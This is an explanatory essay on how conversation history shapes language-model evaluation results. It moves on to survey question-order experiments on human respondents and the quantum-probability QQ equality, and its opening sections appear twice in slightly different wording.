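# How conversation history affects evaluations of language models

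## Why earlier turns matter to a measurement

A large language model is a computer program that generates text in response to text. In chat products such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, the user and the model exchange messages, and each message is one *turn*. Developers, academic researchers and regulators run evaluations to learn how capable these models are and how they behave. An evaluation gives a model a set of *test items* (questions or tasks) and scores its answers.

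Most evaluations pose each item in an empty conversation, or pose all the items in one fixed order. In ordinary use, a question often comes after a system prompt (standing instructions from the company that runs the product), several earlier messages and the model's replies to them. These make up the question's *history*, and a model can answer the same question differently after a different history. Tannenbaum (2026), in *Beyond the Final Prompt*, took the last user message from each of 180 recorded conversations and had GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, answer it once with the whole conversation as input and once with that message alone. A second model compared the two answers and, in an estimated 44.7% of cases (95% interval 34% to 56%), judged them different enough to change what the user would do.

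### How the history reaches the model

A chat model carries nothing over from one reply to the next. OpenAI describes each request to its models as "independent and stateless", so the software has to send the whole conversation again each time. The input for the tenth reply, for example, includes the system prompt, all ten user messages and the model's nine earlier replies. Anthropic's developer guide *Context windows* says that each reply "becomes part of the input for the next turn". A wrong guess in the first reply is therefore part of the text from which the model generates the second.

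Some services store the transcript so that a developer can send only the new message. The model still receives the earlier text, and OpenAI bills for all of it as input.

Because the software supplies the transcript, the replies in it need not come from the model. Anthropic tells developers that they may write "synthetic assistant messages" and present them as the model's earlier turns. A tester can give a model its *own history*, with replies it generated, or a *borrowed history*, with replies from another model or the experimenter. The choice can affect the result. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, took real conversations and blanked out all the earlier replies before asking four models for the next one. Blanking out borrowed replies lowered quality modestly, while blanking out a model's own replies often left quality about the same.

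Products can also change the transcript before it reaches the model. Every model has a context window, a limit on how much text it can take in and generate at once. On the current large Claude models, the limit is a million tokens (word pieces). Chat products may drop the oldest turns as a conversation approaches the limit, and Anthropic tells its paying users that the Claude app can summarise earlier messages to make room. Many recent models also generate private reasoning before they reply. Anthropic keeps this reasoning in the history by default for newer Claude models and removes it for older ones, so two versions can receive different inputs even when the conversation looks the same to the user.

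Text from outside the conversation can also enter the model's context. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the product can draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail. So a new chat in an ordinary account may not start empty. A tester who wants a clean start has to open a temporary chat and choose the unpersonalised setting before typing anything.

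Tannenbaum concludes that an evaluation should handle the transcript the same way the product does, since otherwise it measures a different system. A good summary of the earlier turns may not be a safe substitute for them. When he replaced those turns with a summary of at most 160 words, the judge's average satisfaction score hardly changed (3.78 out of 4, against 3.80 with the full conversation), yet 30.8% of the answers differed in a way that mattered to the user.

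### Three ways to set a test

Testers usually give each item a *fresh context*, a conversation that holds only the test question and sometimes a system prompt. No item can influence another, and anyone can repeat the test, but testers can't use this method to measure how earlier turns affect a model's answers.

A tester can instead ask many items in one conversation. This makes *carryover* possible, where an item, or the answer to it, influences the next. Carryover can be small. In *When AI Takes the Couch*, Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues (2025) put psychotherapy questions to ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini and counted recurring themes in the answers, such as shame or fear of replacement. Removing the conversational history changed the density of these themes by 0.13 standard deviations. The 95% interval, from −0.15 to 0.41, includes zero but also effects that few people would call negligible,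 and averaging over three model families could hide changes in opposite directions.

A different design breaks one task into pieces and reveals them over several turns. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave five models 627 tasks in six families, including code, database queries and school mathematics, either complete in one message or piece by piece. All five models scored lower when the task came in pieces, with drops between 0.137 and 0.224 on a scale from 0 to 1. The drop cannot be attributed to the earlier replies alone, because the design also changes when the model gets the information it needs. This also differs from *carryover* between separate questions, because there is only one question, and it is incomplete until the last piece arrives.

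*TurnWise* (2026) compares each model's replies in multi-turn conversations with its own replies to equivalent single messages. Each model, weak or strong, therefore has its own baseline, and a win rate below 50% for the multi-turn replies indicates a loss that general ability does not explain.

### The quantity at stake

Let s(q, h) be the expected score on item q after history h, meaning the average score over many independent attempts at the same input. The score may be a mark for a correct answer, or simply 1 if the model does some particular thing and 0 if it does not. A fresh-context test estimates s(q, empty), averaged over the items in the test. *Deployed behaviour* is how often the model does the thing in actual use, and it is a different average:

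D = Σ p(q, h) × s(q, h)

Here p(q, h) is the share of use in which question q follows history h, and the sum runs over all pairs that occur.

The formula uses pairs of questions and histories because the two are not independent. For example, "Which one would you choose?" makes sense only after someone has mentioned some options. Huang and colleagues estimated that 36.4% of user messages in the middle of real conversations could stand alone. For those, s(q, empty) is at least a score on the same question. For many of the others, removing the history changes the question, and a low score may mean only that the question can't be answered without the history.

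Inferring D from s(q, empty) requires an argument. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) argues that a model's harmless behavior on a safety benchmark is not evidence about deployment "without a linking assumption". It compares the prompts in two such benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries. On a measure of shared wording, the benchmark prompts score 0.18 for similarity to one another and only 0.057 for similarity to the real queries. This gap concerns only q, so even a test with perfectly typical questions would require assuming that history makes no difference on average or, if the aim is only to rank models, that it makes the same difference to all of them.

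Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, object that writing down a probability distribution p over conversations does not show that future conversations will follow it. What a user types next depends on the user's aims, the interface and the model's last reply. I read this as an objection to careless averages more than to averaging itself. It does mean that D is specific to one model in one product, with a particular set of users, over a stated period.

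## Why earlier turns matter to a measurement

A large language model is a computer program that takes text as input and generates text in response. In chat products such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, the user and the model exchange messages, and each message is one *turn*. Developers, academic researchers and regulators run evaluations to learn how capable these models are and how they behave. An evaluation gives a model a set of *test items* (questions or tasks) and scores its answers.

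Most evaluations ask each question in an empty conversation or ask all the questions in one fixed order. In ordinary use, a question often follows a system prompt (standing instructions from the company that runs the product), several earlier messages and the model's replies to them. This *history* can change how the model answers the same question. Tannenbaum (2026), in *Beyond the Final Prompt*, took the last user message from each of 180 recorded conversations and had GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, answer it once with the whole conversation as input and once with the last message alone. A second model judged that the two answers differed enough to change what the user would do in an estimated 44.7% of cases (95% interval 34% to 56%).

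### How the history reaches the model

A chat model carries nothing over from one reply to the next, so the software around it has to supply the conversation again every time. OpenAI describes each request to its models as "independent and stateless". The input for the first reply is the system prompt and the user's first message. The input for the second also includes the model's first reply and the user's second message. Anthropic's developer guide *Context windows* explains that each reply "becomes part of the input for the next turn". A wrong guess in the first reply is therefore part of the text from which the model generates the second.

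Some services store the transcript so that a developer can send only the new message. The model still receives all the earlier text as input, and OpenAI bills for it.

Because the software supplies the transcript, the replies in it need not come from the model. Anthropic tells developers that they may write "synthetic assistant messages" and present them as the model's earlier turns. A tester can therefore give a model its *own history*, containing replies it generated, or a *borrowed history*, containing replies from another model or the experimenter. The choice can affect the result. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) asked four models for the next reply in real conversations, with all the earlier replies either kept or blanked out. Blanking out borrowed replies modestly lowered the quality of the next reply, but when the earlier replies were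 the model's own, the next reply was often about as good without them.

Products also change the transcript before it reaches the model. Every model has a context window, a limit on how much text it can take in and generate at once, which is a million tokens (word pieces) on most current Claude models. Chat products may drop the oldest turns as a conversation grows, and Anthropic tells paying users that the Claude app can summarise earlier messages to make room. Many recent models also generate reasoning before they reply. Anthropic keeps that reasoning in the history by default for newer Claude models but strips it out for older ones, so two versions can receive different inputs from a conversation that looks the same to the user.

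Text from outside the conversation can also enter the model's context. ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. A new chat in an ordinary account may therefore not start empty. To exclude this material, a tester has to open a temporary chat and choose the unpersonalised setting before the conversation begins.

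Tannenbaum concludes that an evaluation should handle the transcript the same way the product does, since otherwise it measures a different system. Even a good summary may not be a safe substitute for the full text. When Tannenbaum replaced the earlier turns with a summary of at most 160 words, the judge's average satisfaction score barely changed (3.78 out of 4, against 3.80 with the full conversation), yet 30.8% of the answers differed in a way that could change what the user did.

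### Three ways to set a test

Testers usually give each item a *fresh context*, a conversation that contains only the test question and the system prompt, if there is one. Items then cannot influence each other, and other testers can easily repeat the procedure. However, testers cannot use this method to learn how earlier turns affect a model's answers.

A tester can instead ask many items in one conversation. Each item then has the earlier items and answers as its history, which allows *carryover*, where an item or its answer influences the next. Carryover can be small. Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Takes the Couch*, put psychotherapy questions to ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini and counted recurring themes in the answers, such as shame or fear of replacement. Removing the conversational history changed the density of these themes by only 0.13 standard deviations. The 95%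 interval, from −0.15 to 0.41, includes zero, but it also includes effects that few people would call negligible. An average over three model families could also hide changes in opposite directions.

The remaining design breaks one task into pieces and reveals them over several turns. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave five models 627 tasks, including code, database queries and school mathematics, either all at once or piece by piece. All five models scored lower when they received the tasks piece by piece, by 0.137 to 0.224 on a scale from 0 to 1. The earlier replies alone may not explain the drop, because the design also changes when the model gets the information it needs.

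*TurnWise* (2026) compares each model's replies in multi-turn conversations with the same model's replies to equivalent single messages. Because each model is its own baseline, a win rate below 50% for the multi-turn replies suggests a loss in quality that general ability does not explain.

### The quantity at stake

Let s(q, h) be the expected score on item q after history h, meaning the average score over many independent attempts at the same input. The score may be a mark for a correct answer, or simply 1 if the model does some particular thing and 0 if it does not. A fresh-context test estimates s(q, empty), averaged over the items in the test. *Deployed behaviour* is how often the model does the thing in actual use, and it is a different average:

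D = Σ p(q, h) × s(q, h)

Here p(q, h) is the share of use in which question q follows history h, and the sum runs over all pairs that occur.

The formula uses pairs because questions and histories are not paired at random. For example, "Which one would you choose?" makes sense only after someone has mentioned options. Huang and colleagues estimated that 36.4% of the user messages in their multi-turn conversations could stand alone. For those messages, s(q, empty) is at least a score on the same question. For many of the others, removing the history changes the question, and a low s(q, empty) may mean only that nobody could have answered it without the history.

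Inferring D from s(q, empty) therefore requires an argument. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) argues that a safety benchmark on which a model does no harm provides no information about deployment without a "linking assumption". It compares the prompts in two such benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries. On a measure of shared wording, the benchmark prompts score 0.18 against one another but only 0.057 against the real queries. This gap concerns only the questions, q. Even if the questions were perfectly typical, we would still have to assume that history makes no difference on average or, if the aim is only to rank models, that it makes the same difference to all of them.

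It is also hard to know p. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, object that writing down a probability distribution over conversations does not show that future conversations will follow it. A user's next message depends on the user's aims, the interface and the model's last reply. D still has meaning, but only for a particular product and set of users over a stated period.

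In the OpenAI study *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) use notation that reflects this dependence. They write r(X) for the rate at which model X misbehaves in its own deployment, and r(X→Y) for the rate when X writes the next reply in conversations from the deployment of an earlier model, Y. A developer can measure r(X→Y) before release by *replay*, which takes a recorded conversation up to a user message and has the new model continue from there. r(X) exists only once people have used X.

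If an evaluation samples user messages at random, a conversation with forty messages counts forty times as much as a conversation with one. Giving every conversation equal weight instead would shift the average towards short histories, which would make a model that gets worse as conversations lengthen look better.

### How a ranking can reverse

Suppose models A and B take the same test twice, first in a fresh context and then after a long conversation history, and that each condition accounts for half of actual use.

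| | Fresh context | After long histories | Average in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 60% | 70% |
| Model B | 76% | 70% | 73% |

Model A leads model B by four points on a fresh-context leaderboard but trails it by three points in use. The fresh-context test still measured s(q, empty) correctly for both models.

Which model is better in use depends on w, the share of use that has long histories. A averages 80 − 20w and B averages 76 − 6w, so they are equal when w is 2/7, or about 29%. Below that, A is the better model in use as well. A tester who knows both scores for each model but not w cannot say which to prefer. This is one reason to weight results by how common each type of history is.

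In general, the ranking reverses when the difference between the models' losses, multiplied by w, exceeds the leader's head start. In the example, 14 points times one half is 7, which exceeds the head start of 4. Li and colleagues found that unequal losses were common among the real models they tested. Grok 4.5 scored highest when it received tasks whole, but GPT-5.6 Luna lost less when the tasks came in pieces (0.137, against 0.164 for Grok). These losses differ by only 0.027, so Luna would overtake Grok only if Grok's head start were smaller than that.

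### Noise, real effects and confounding

When scores vary with history, people are apt to call history a "confounder". The word covers three situations that call for different responses.

Conversation history can add random noise to a test score. If a tester draws histories at random, some will suit the model better than others, and the average score will vary from one run to the next. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the variance of a test score into a part from the choice of questions and a part from the different answers a model gives to the same question. Random histories add a third part, which is small in the invented example. Suppose every item has the same chance of success. Model A's chance is then 0.8 with half the histories and 0.6 with the other half, which gives a variance of 0.01. The total variance of a single right-or-wrong answer at 70% is 0.21.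 History therefore accounts for less than a twentieth of the variance, even though it changes A's success rate by twenty points. Taking more samples reduces the noise from all three sources.

Random variation can also look like an effect of history. Tannenbaum generated one answer per condition, but a model sometimes gives different answers to the same input, so an unknown part of the 44.7% is ordinary variation between attempts. The temperature setting controls the randomness of a model's output, but setting it to zero does not remove the problem. Li and colleagues reran 60 of their experimental changes two more times at temperature zero, and only 43 gave the same kind of result all three times.

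Model A's fall from 80% to 60% is a real effect of conversation history, so the measurement should include it if the histories in the test resemble those in use. Asking every item in a fresh context would hide the effect, but users would still encounter it. Huang and colleagues found effects of this kind in GPT-5.2. In about 14% of 729 replies, the model carried over something unwanted from its earlier replies, such as an invented fact or code that no longer fitted the request. They took the 96 cases in the three most common categories, replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, and generated the answers again. The fault disappeared in all 96, so the length of the history alone cannot explain the faults. However, some might have disappeared by chance, and a rerun with the original replies in place would be needed to tell how many.

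Confounding proper occurs when history differs systematically between the things being compared and the tester attributes the difference in scores to something else. Suppose that 20% of A's recorded conversations have long histories and 80% of B's do. A then averages 76% and B 71.2%, so A looks nearly five points better, although B is ahead at an even mix. Collecting more conversations in the same proportions would narrow the uncertainty around these averages without correcting the error. Test items in a fixed order have the same problem. The fortieth question always follows thirty-nine others, so the tester cannot separate its difficulty from the effect of its position. Comparisons between model versions can also be confounded. Williams and colleagues compared rates of misbehaviour within and between successive GPT-5 releases, and they caution that changes to the system prompt during the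 same period confounded the comparison.

Whether a difference in histories is a confounder depends on the question. If A has short conversations because its users bring simple errands, we learn nothing about A from the mix. If the conversations are short because A solves problems quickly, the mix is one of A's effects. The 4.8-point gap has two parts. Given B's mix of histories, A would score 64%, 7.2 points below B, and moving A from B's mix to its own adds 12 points. Someone choosing a model for users whose habits will not change should look at the 7.2-point deficit. The 12 points count in A's favour only to the extent that A caused its own mix.

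### What a tester can do with a model

Survey researchers have long known that earlier questions can change people's answers to later ones. Because humans "cannot completely forget their previous thoughts", as Wang puts it, researchers cannot ask the same person a question twice as if for the first time, so they have to compare groups of people. But a tester can sample a model's response to exactly the same input many times, and so estimate s(q, h) for a single history.

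The tester can also change part of the conversation history and keep the rest the same. Li and colleagues replaced every earlier reply in 2,973 piece-by-piece conversations with the word "Acknowledged" and had the models generate the final answer again. The average score rose slightly, from 0.550 to 0.577, but the effect varied widely by task. Scores rose by 0.223 on tasks that required the model to call software functions and fell by 0.133 on code, presumably because earlier drafts are useful there.

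The researchers then replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 151 of these, at least one replacement improved the final score. Conversations chosen because they went badly tend to improve on any second attempt, so the researchers also reran 40 conversations on one model, Qwen3-14B, both with and without the edits. The edited versions still scored 0.085 higher on average.

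A tester can control the visible text of a conversation exactly, but can invent the reasoning behind an earlier reply less freely than the reply itself, because Anthropic attaches cryptographic signatures to its models' reasoning. An edited conversation also keeps the user's later messages unchanged, although a real user might well have responded differently to a different reply.

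## Question-order experiments on people

Survey researchers test whether one question affects the answers to another by randomly dividing respondents into two groups and giving each group the questions in a different order. Because the division is random, the two groups should hold similar opinions. If their answers differ by more than sampling error, the order is responsible. In *Thoughts on the Nature of Context Effects* (1992), Smith counted nearly 100 studies of order effects, most of which used this *split-ballot* design.

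### Reporters and politicians

In 1948, Hyman and Sheatsley asked Americans whether the United States should let in Communist news reporters, and 37% said yes. Among respondents who were first asked whether a Communist country like Russia should let in American reporters, 73% said the United States should let in Communist ones. *Generalization of Classic Question Order Effects Across Cultures* (Stark, Silber and colleagues, 2018) cites this as a classic case and notes that Schuman and Presser found a considerably smaller effect in 1980.

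Smith gives the counts from Schuman and Presser's version, which had 344 respondents. They show how the two answers fitted together. (The column headings in the chapter contradict its text, and the table below follows the text.)

| | Communist reporters first | American reporters first |
|---|---|---|
| Admit both | 57% | 74% |
| Admit neither | 33% | 14% |
| Admit only the Americans | 9% | 9% |
| Admit only the Communists | 1% | 3% |

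Support for Communist reporters was 57% when that question came first and 76% when it came second, a gap of 19 points compared with 36 in 1948. Support for American reporters fell from 83% when that question came first to 66% when it came second. In both orders, about nine people in ten gave the same answer to both questions, but the order strongly affected whether that answer was yes or no.

Question order can also shift opinions about individual people. In September 1997, Gallup asked 1,002 Americans whether President Bill Clinton was honest and trustworthy and whether Vice President Al Gore was. Half were asked about Clinton first and half about Gore first. Clinton's rating was 50% when he came first and 57% when he came second, while Gore's was 68% when he came first and 60% when he came second. The gap between them was therefore 18 points using only first-position answers and 3 points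 using only second-position answers.

Moore called this pattern *consistency*, because the two ratings moved closer together, and found three others in Gallup's polls. *A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests* (Wang and Busemeyer, 2013) gives the figures for people who answered yes or no to both questions. Newt Gingrich's honesty rating fell from 48% to 41% when the question about him followed one about Bob Dole, and Dole's rose from 69% to 71% after Gingrich, so the gap widened. On each of two questions about hostility between black and white Americans, the share who saw widespread hostility was about ten points or more higher when the question came second. Support for making two disgraced baseball players, Pete Rose and Shoeless Joe Jackson, eligible for the Hall of Fame was about 12 points lower for each when he was asked about second.

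### Two experiments in twelve countries

Most of the classic experiments used American respondents and English questionnaires. Between 2013 and 2015, Stark and colleagues repeated two of them with 25,640 respondents in 14 probability samples from 12 countries. For each effect, they specified in advance a condition it should require, so finding no effect in a country where that condition was not met could support the theory.

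In the first experiment, in 1947, Gallup asked Americans whether labor unions should be permitted to spend money to help elect or defeat candidates, and whether businesses should. Support for union spending was 23% when that question came first and 16% when it followed the business question. Support for business spending rose from 13% to 24% when that question came second. Schuman and Ludwig later attributed these shifts to a *norm of even-handedness*, under which people who have just granted or refused a right to one of two rival groups feel obliged to treat the other the same way.

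If this is right, the order effect requires people to favour one group over the other to begin with, since otherwise there is no inconsistency to correct. People favoured one group in seven of the eleven samples that received these questions. In the United States, Canada, the Netherlands and Britain, unions had more support than businesses when each question came first, and support for business spending was 4 to 6 points higher after the union question. In Denmark and Taiwan, businesses had more support, and support for union spending was about 5 points higher in both after the business question. The two German samples, Norway and Sweden showed no significant preference between the groups and no significant order effect.

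Iceland was the exception. Icelanders preferred business spending, so asking about businesses first should have raised support for unions, but support for unions did not change. Instead, support for businesses rose by 4 points when the union question came first.

In the other experiment, respondents said whether a pregnant woman should be able to get a legal abortion in two situations: if she is married and does not want any more children, and if there is a strong chance of a serious defect in the baby. In 1979, Schuman and Presser found that support in the first situation was almost 13 percentage points lower when the birth-defect question came first. Support in the birth-defect situation was about the same in either order (84% and 83%). Both leading explanations for the drop depend on people seeing a birth defect as the better reason for an abortion. The table shows selected results.

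| | No more children, in first position | No more children, after birth defect | Birth defect, in first position |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1979 | 61% | 48% | 84% |
| United States, 2014 (Gallup) | 65% | 55% | 73% |
| Germany (GESIS panel) | 78% | 57% | 89% |
| Japan | 41% | 43% | 67% |
| Denmark | 92% | 82% | 91% |
| Norway | 86% | 75% | 86% |
| Sweden | 93% | 90% | 95% |

Eleven of the fourteen samples met the condition, and support fell in all of them except Japan, although one of the two American drops (5.5 points) was only marginally significant. In Denmark, Norway and Sweden, respondents supported abortion about equally in both situations, so neither explanation predicts an order effect, yet support fell by 10, 11 and 3 points. Across the samples, the size of the order effect was almost unrelated to the difference in support between the two situations when each was asked about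 first (a correlation of 0.07).

For the spending questions, the condition correctly predicted whether there would be an effect in ten of eleven samples. For the abortion questions, it was correct in ten of fourteen, which was worse than predicting an effect in every sample, as that would have been correct in thirteen.

Question order barely changed which countries appeared most permissive, even though it shifted the percentages by as much as 20 points. For each of the four questions, the correlation across countries between the first-position and second-position percentages was between 0.91 and 0.99. The comparison held because the shifts were similar enough across countries. A ranking of language models relies on the same assumption if the test leaves out their usual conversation histories.

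### Why an earlier question changes a later answer

Even-handedness fits the results on political spending well, but some of the same pattern would appear if some respondents simply repeated their first answer. Repetition would move answers to the second question towards those to the first only where the two groups differ in popularity. It should lower support for the more popular group when that group comes second, and raise support for the less popular group when that one does. Both effects appeared in the United States and Canada, but in the Netherlands, Britain, Denmark and Taiwan only the less popular group's support changed, and it rose. People in those four places seem to have been more willing to extend a right for the sake of fairness than to withdraw one.

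Stark and colleagues found little evidence that education altered the effect of order on the spending answers. Only two of their 44 tests were significant, about as many as chance would produce. Educated respondents might have been expected to show a smaller effect, because if they already thought of fairness at the first question, the second would have less to change.

**Subtraction.** In ordinary conversation, people do not ask for information they have just received, so a survey respondent may assume that each new question asks about something new. When the question about not wanting more children comes first, the respondent may count a possible birth defect among the woman's reasons. When it follows a separate question about birth defects, the respondent may infer that the interviewer means other reasons, which may seem weaker.

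There is good evidence against subtraction as the explanation of the abortion effect. Bishop, Oldendick and Tuchfarber asked people why they favoured or opposed legal abortion for a married woman who wants no more children, and none of them mentioned birth defects. Smith looked at people who opposed abortion even for a birth defect, and so had no good reason to subtract. When the birth-defect question came first, their support for abortion for a woman who wants no more children still fell from 19% to 6%. Among people who accepted abortion for a birth defect, it fell by nearly the same amount, from 69% to 56%. Only 52 opponents were asked in one order and 47 in the other, so their drop is uncertain, but it does not suggest subtraction.

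Smith proposes *redefinition* as an alternative. When the question about a woman who wants no more children follows one about a specific medical problem, respondents may think it excludes any special circumstances. This would change the question's meaning for everyone, including people who object to abortion for a birth defect.

**Perceptual contrast.** A block of medium weight feels light to someone who has just lifted a heavy one. Similarly, not wanting another child may seem a weaker reason for an abortion right after respondents consider a more compelling one. Contrast could also affect people who reject both reasons, if they see one as better than the other, so Smith's test does not rule it out. The Scandinavian results are harder to reconcile with this explanation. Stark and colleagues suggest that yes-or-no answers may be too coarse to show a difference that respondents perceive. Someone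 asked whether each of two stones is light or heavy could call both heavy, even if one weighs much more. A rating scale would test this. The contrast explanation would also need to account for why the effect was no larger in countries where the two reasons differed more.

**A general question after a specific one.** Schwarz, Strack and Mai (1991) asked people how satisfied they were with their marriage and with their life as a whole. When the life question came first, the two answers correlated at 0.32. When the marriage question came first, the correlation rose to 0.67. Respondents had their marriage fresh in mind and used it to judge their life, an effect called *assimilation*. For a third group, the interviewer announced both questions before asking them, again with marriage first, and the correlation fell to 0.18. These respondents seem to have treated the questions as a pair and left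 marriage out of their answer about life because they had already covered it. Happily married people who do this may rate their life lower than if they had counted their marriage, an effect called *contrast*.

The same two questions in the same order can produce opposite effects, depending on whether the respondent takes the general question to include the specific one. American surveys have found both effects. In the data Smith analysed, asking about marriage first made married people more likely to call themselves very happy in general, while a similar experiment by Schuman and Presser found the opposite.

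### When the effect depends on the earlier answer

These explanations differ on whether the respondent's answer to the earlier question matters. Redefinition can occur whatever the answer was, but the pressure to be even-handed depends on it, because people who have granted a right are pushed in the opposite direction from people who have refused one. Until the early 1980s, nearly every study compared only the overall percentages, which could not show whether the earlier answer mattered.

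Smith (1982), in *Conditional Order Effects*, reexamined six experiments, comparing people who had given different answers to the earlier question. In four of them, the order effect occurred wholly or mainly among people who had given a particular answer. By 1992 Smith had ten examples, and in eight of them the order effect depended on the earlier answer.

Question order can affect how happy people say they are. Among people who called their marriage very happy, 48% also called themselves very happy in general when the general question came first, and 56% did when the marriage question came first. For people in less happy marriages, the figures were 9% and 12%. In another experiment, respondents said whether they agreed that the rich get richer and the poor get poorer, along with other statements about feeling powerless or ignored. Among those who agreed about the rich and poor, 12% expressed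 a great deal of confidence in major companies when the statements came first, and 23% did when the confidence question came first. Among those who disagreed, 39% did in either order.

An average over all respondents can therefore understate how many people the order affects, and could even hide opposite effects. Smith divided the same respondents by how many of six such statements they accepted. Confidence in companies fell by 23 points among people who accepted three, and rose by 11 points among those who accepted none. However, the rise comes from only 108 people and could easily be chance.

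Comparing people by their earlier answer is less reliable when question order changes that answer too. In the experiment on reporters, 74 people refused to admit Communists when that question came first, but only 40 did when it came second. Those 40 had refused even after considering American reporters, so they were probably firmer opponents on average. The two groups were no longer random samples of the same population. The confidence experiment has less of this problem because nearly equal numbers accepted the statement about the rich and poor in each order.

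Two people who hear the same questions in the same order may thus be in different situations by the second question.

### A regularity in the order effects

Wang and Busemeyer found an unexpected pattern in data like Gallup's. Take two yes-or-no questions, A and B, and write p(AyBn) for the probability that someone who hears A first answers yes to A and then no to B. The *QQ equality* (for "quantum question") is:

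p(AyBn) + p(AnBy) = p(ByAn) + p(BnAy)

The left side is the probability that a person's two answers differ when A comes first, and the right side is the same probability when B comes first. So the order may change how many people say yes to either question, but should not change how many give different answers to the two.

In the Clinton–Gore poll, the share of respondents who answered the two questions differently was 0.221 (0.0447 + 0.1767) with Clinton first and 0.225 (0.1991 + 0.0255) with Gore first. In the reporters experiment, the shares were 10% in one order and 12% in the other, a difference well within sampling error. A single poll is a weak test, though. With fewer than 450 usable respondents in each order, the Clinton–Gore difference has a standard error of nearly 0.03, so a match to within 0.004 is partly luck.

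*Context Effects Produced by Question Orders Reveal Quantum Nature of Human Judgments* (Wang, Solloway and colleagues, 2014) tested the equality on 70 American national surveys, each with 651 to 3,006 respondents, and found strong support for it.

#### Where the equality comes from

Wang and Busemeyer used the mathematics of quantum mechanics to derive the equality before testing it, without claiming that the brain is a quantum computer. In their model, a person's state of mind is an arrow of length one, and each possible answer has a direction (or, in general, a set of directions). The probability of an answer is the squared length of the arrow's projection onto that direction. After the person answers, the arrow turns to point along the projection, and the next question starts from this new state.

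In an example they constructed, the arrow lies closer to "Gore is honest" (a 96% chance of a yes) than to "Clinton is honest" (70%), and these two directions are 45 degrees apart. Either answer about Gore moves the arrow to 45 degrees from both answers about Clinton, so the chance of a yes about Clinton becomes 50%. Asking about Clinton first likewise changes the chance of a yes about Gore to 50%, so the gap between the two men disappears when each is asked about second.

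The equality follows from a short calculation. Let Δ(A) be the change in the probability of a yes to A when A comes second instead of first, and define Δ(B) the same way. The rules for the arrow imply

Δ(A) = 2p(ByAy) − S and Δ(B) = 2p(AyBy) − S

where S depends on the starting arrow and the two "yes" directions, and is the same in both orders. Subtracting one equation from the other removes S. Writing each Δ as a difference between the probabilities of pairs of answers, and cancelling, then leaves the QQ equality. The result contains no adjustable number, so nobody can tune the model to make it fit.

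The calculation assumes that nothing except the first answer changes the person's state before the second question. Gallup's baseball questions did not meet this assumption, because the interviewer described each player's offence before asking about him. When Rose came first, 34% of respondents gave different answers to the two questions, compared with 19% when Jackson came first. Inside Science reports that the equality also failed in a survey with a third question between the two, as Wang's team had predicted.

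#### Why the fit does not prove a quantum account

Other processes also satisfy the equality. Suppose that a fixed fraction of respondents repeat their first answer, and that everyone else answers the second question as if it had come first. Only the second group can give different answers to the two questions, and their answers do not depend on the order, so the share of respondents who give different answers is the same in both orders. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (Kang, 2026) proves this formally, then applies the equality to a language model.

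This simple process can come close to Gallup's results. The first-position ratings were 50% for Clinton and 68% for Gore. If 40% of people repeat their first answer, Clinton's second-position rating is 0.4 × 68 + 0.6 × 50, or about 57%, and Gore's is about 61%. Gallup found 57% and 60%. If opinions of the two men are otherwise unrelated, 30% of people would give different answers to the two questions, compared with 22% in the poll. But people who trust one running mate are more likely to trust the other, and allowing for this lowers the 30% while the equality still holds.

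Simple repetition is a poor general theory of order effects. It cannot explain why the gap between Gingrich and Dole widened. It also predicts larger effects where the first-position percentages are further apart, but Kang notes that the correlation between predicted and observed effects in the human surveys was only 0.04. More flexible versions do better. Wang and colleagues had challenged others to find a classical explanation, and Kellen, Singmann and Batchelder responded with *Classic-Probability Accounts Of Mirrored (Quantum-Like) Order Effects In Human Judgments*, which describes a family of repeat-choice models that yield the equality, or make it very likely, and account for the same data about as well as the quantum model. The paper also points out that pooling respondents who differ from one another can make some classical models fail tests they should pass.

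*Testing quantum-like models of judgment for question order effect* (Boyer-Kassem, Duchêne and Guerci, 2015) examined the simplest quantum models, in which each answer has exactly one direction. In these models, the chance of a yes to Gore after a yes to Clinton must equal the chance of a yes to Clinton after a yes to Gore, because the angle between two directions is the same whichever one a person starts from. In the Gallup data, these chances are 92% and 74%. The models failed such tests in most of the data sets examined. Proponents of the quantum approach had often treated these models as mere illustrations, although one of the first papers in the field considered no others. Models that give an answer several directions are more general and do not have to meet this requirement, but they are harder to test.

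Researchers also disagree about what happens when an interviewer repeats a question after asking a different one. *Quantum Models for Psychological Measurements* (Khrennikov, Basieva and colleagues, 2014) argues that people usually repeat their original answer, and that standard quantum theory cannot account for both this and order effects. Busemeyer and Wang (2017) reply in *Is there a problem with quantum models of psychological measurements?* with an experiment in which 325 people answered a question about issue A, then B, then A again, for 12 sets of issues. They report that the second answer to A became less certain after B, as quantum theory predicts.

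The equality is therefore useful for ruling out theories of order effects. Any good theory has to predict it in the ordinary case of two adjacent questions, but several quite different theories can.

### What the field could not predict

The QQ equality relates the answers in one order to those in the other. Researchers cannot use it to predict whether a new pair of questions will show an order effect, or in which direction. In 1989, Groves wrote that there seemed to be "no general theory that predicts when such effects" should occur. Smith agreed in 1992, and thought this was due less to a shortage of experiments than to the number of different processes that are all called order effects.

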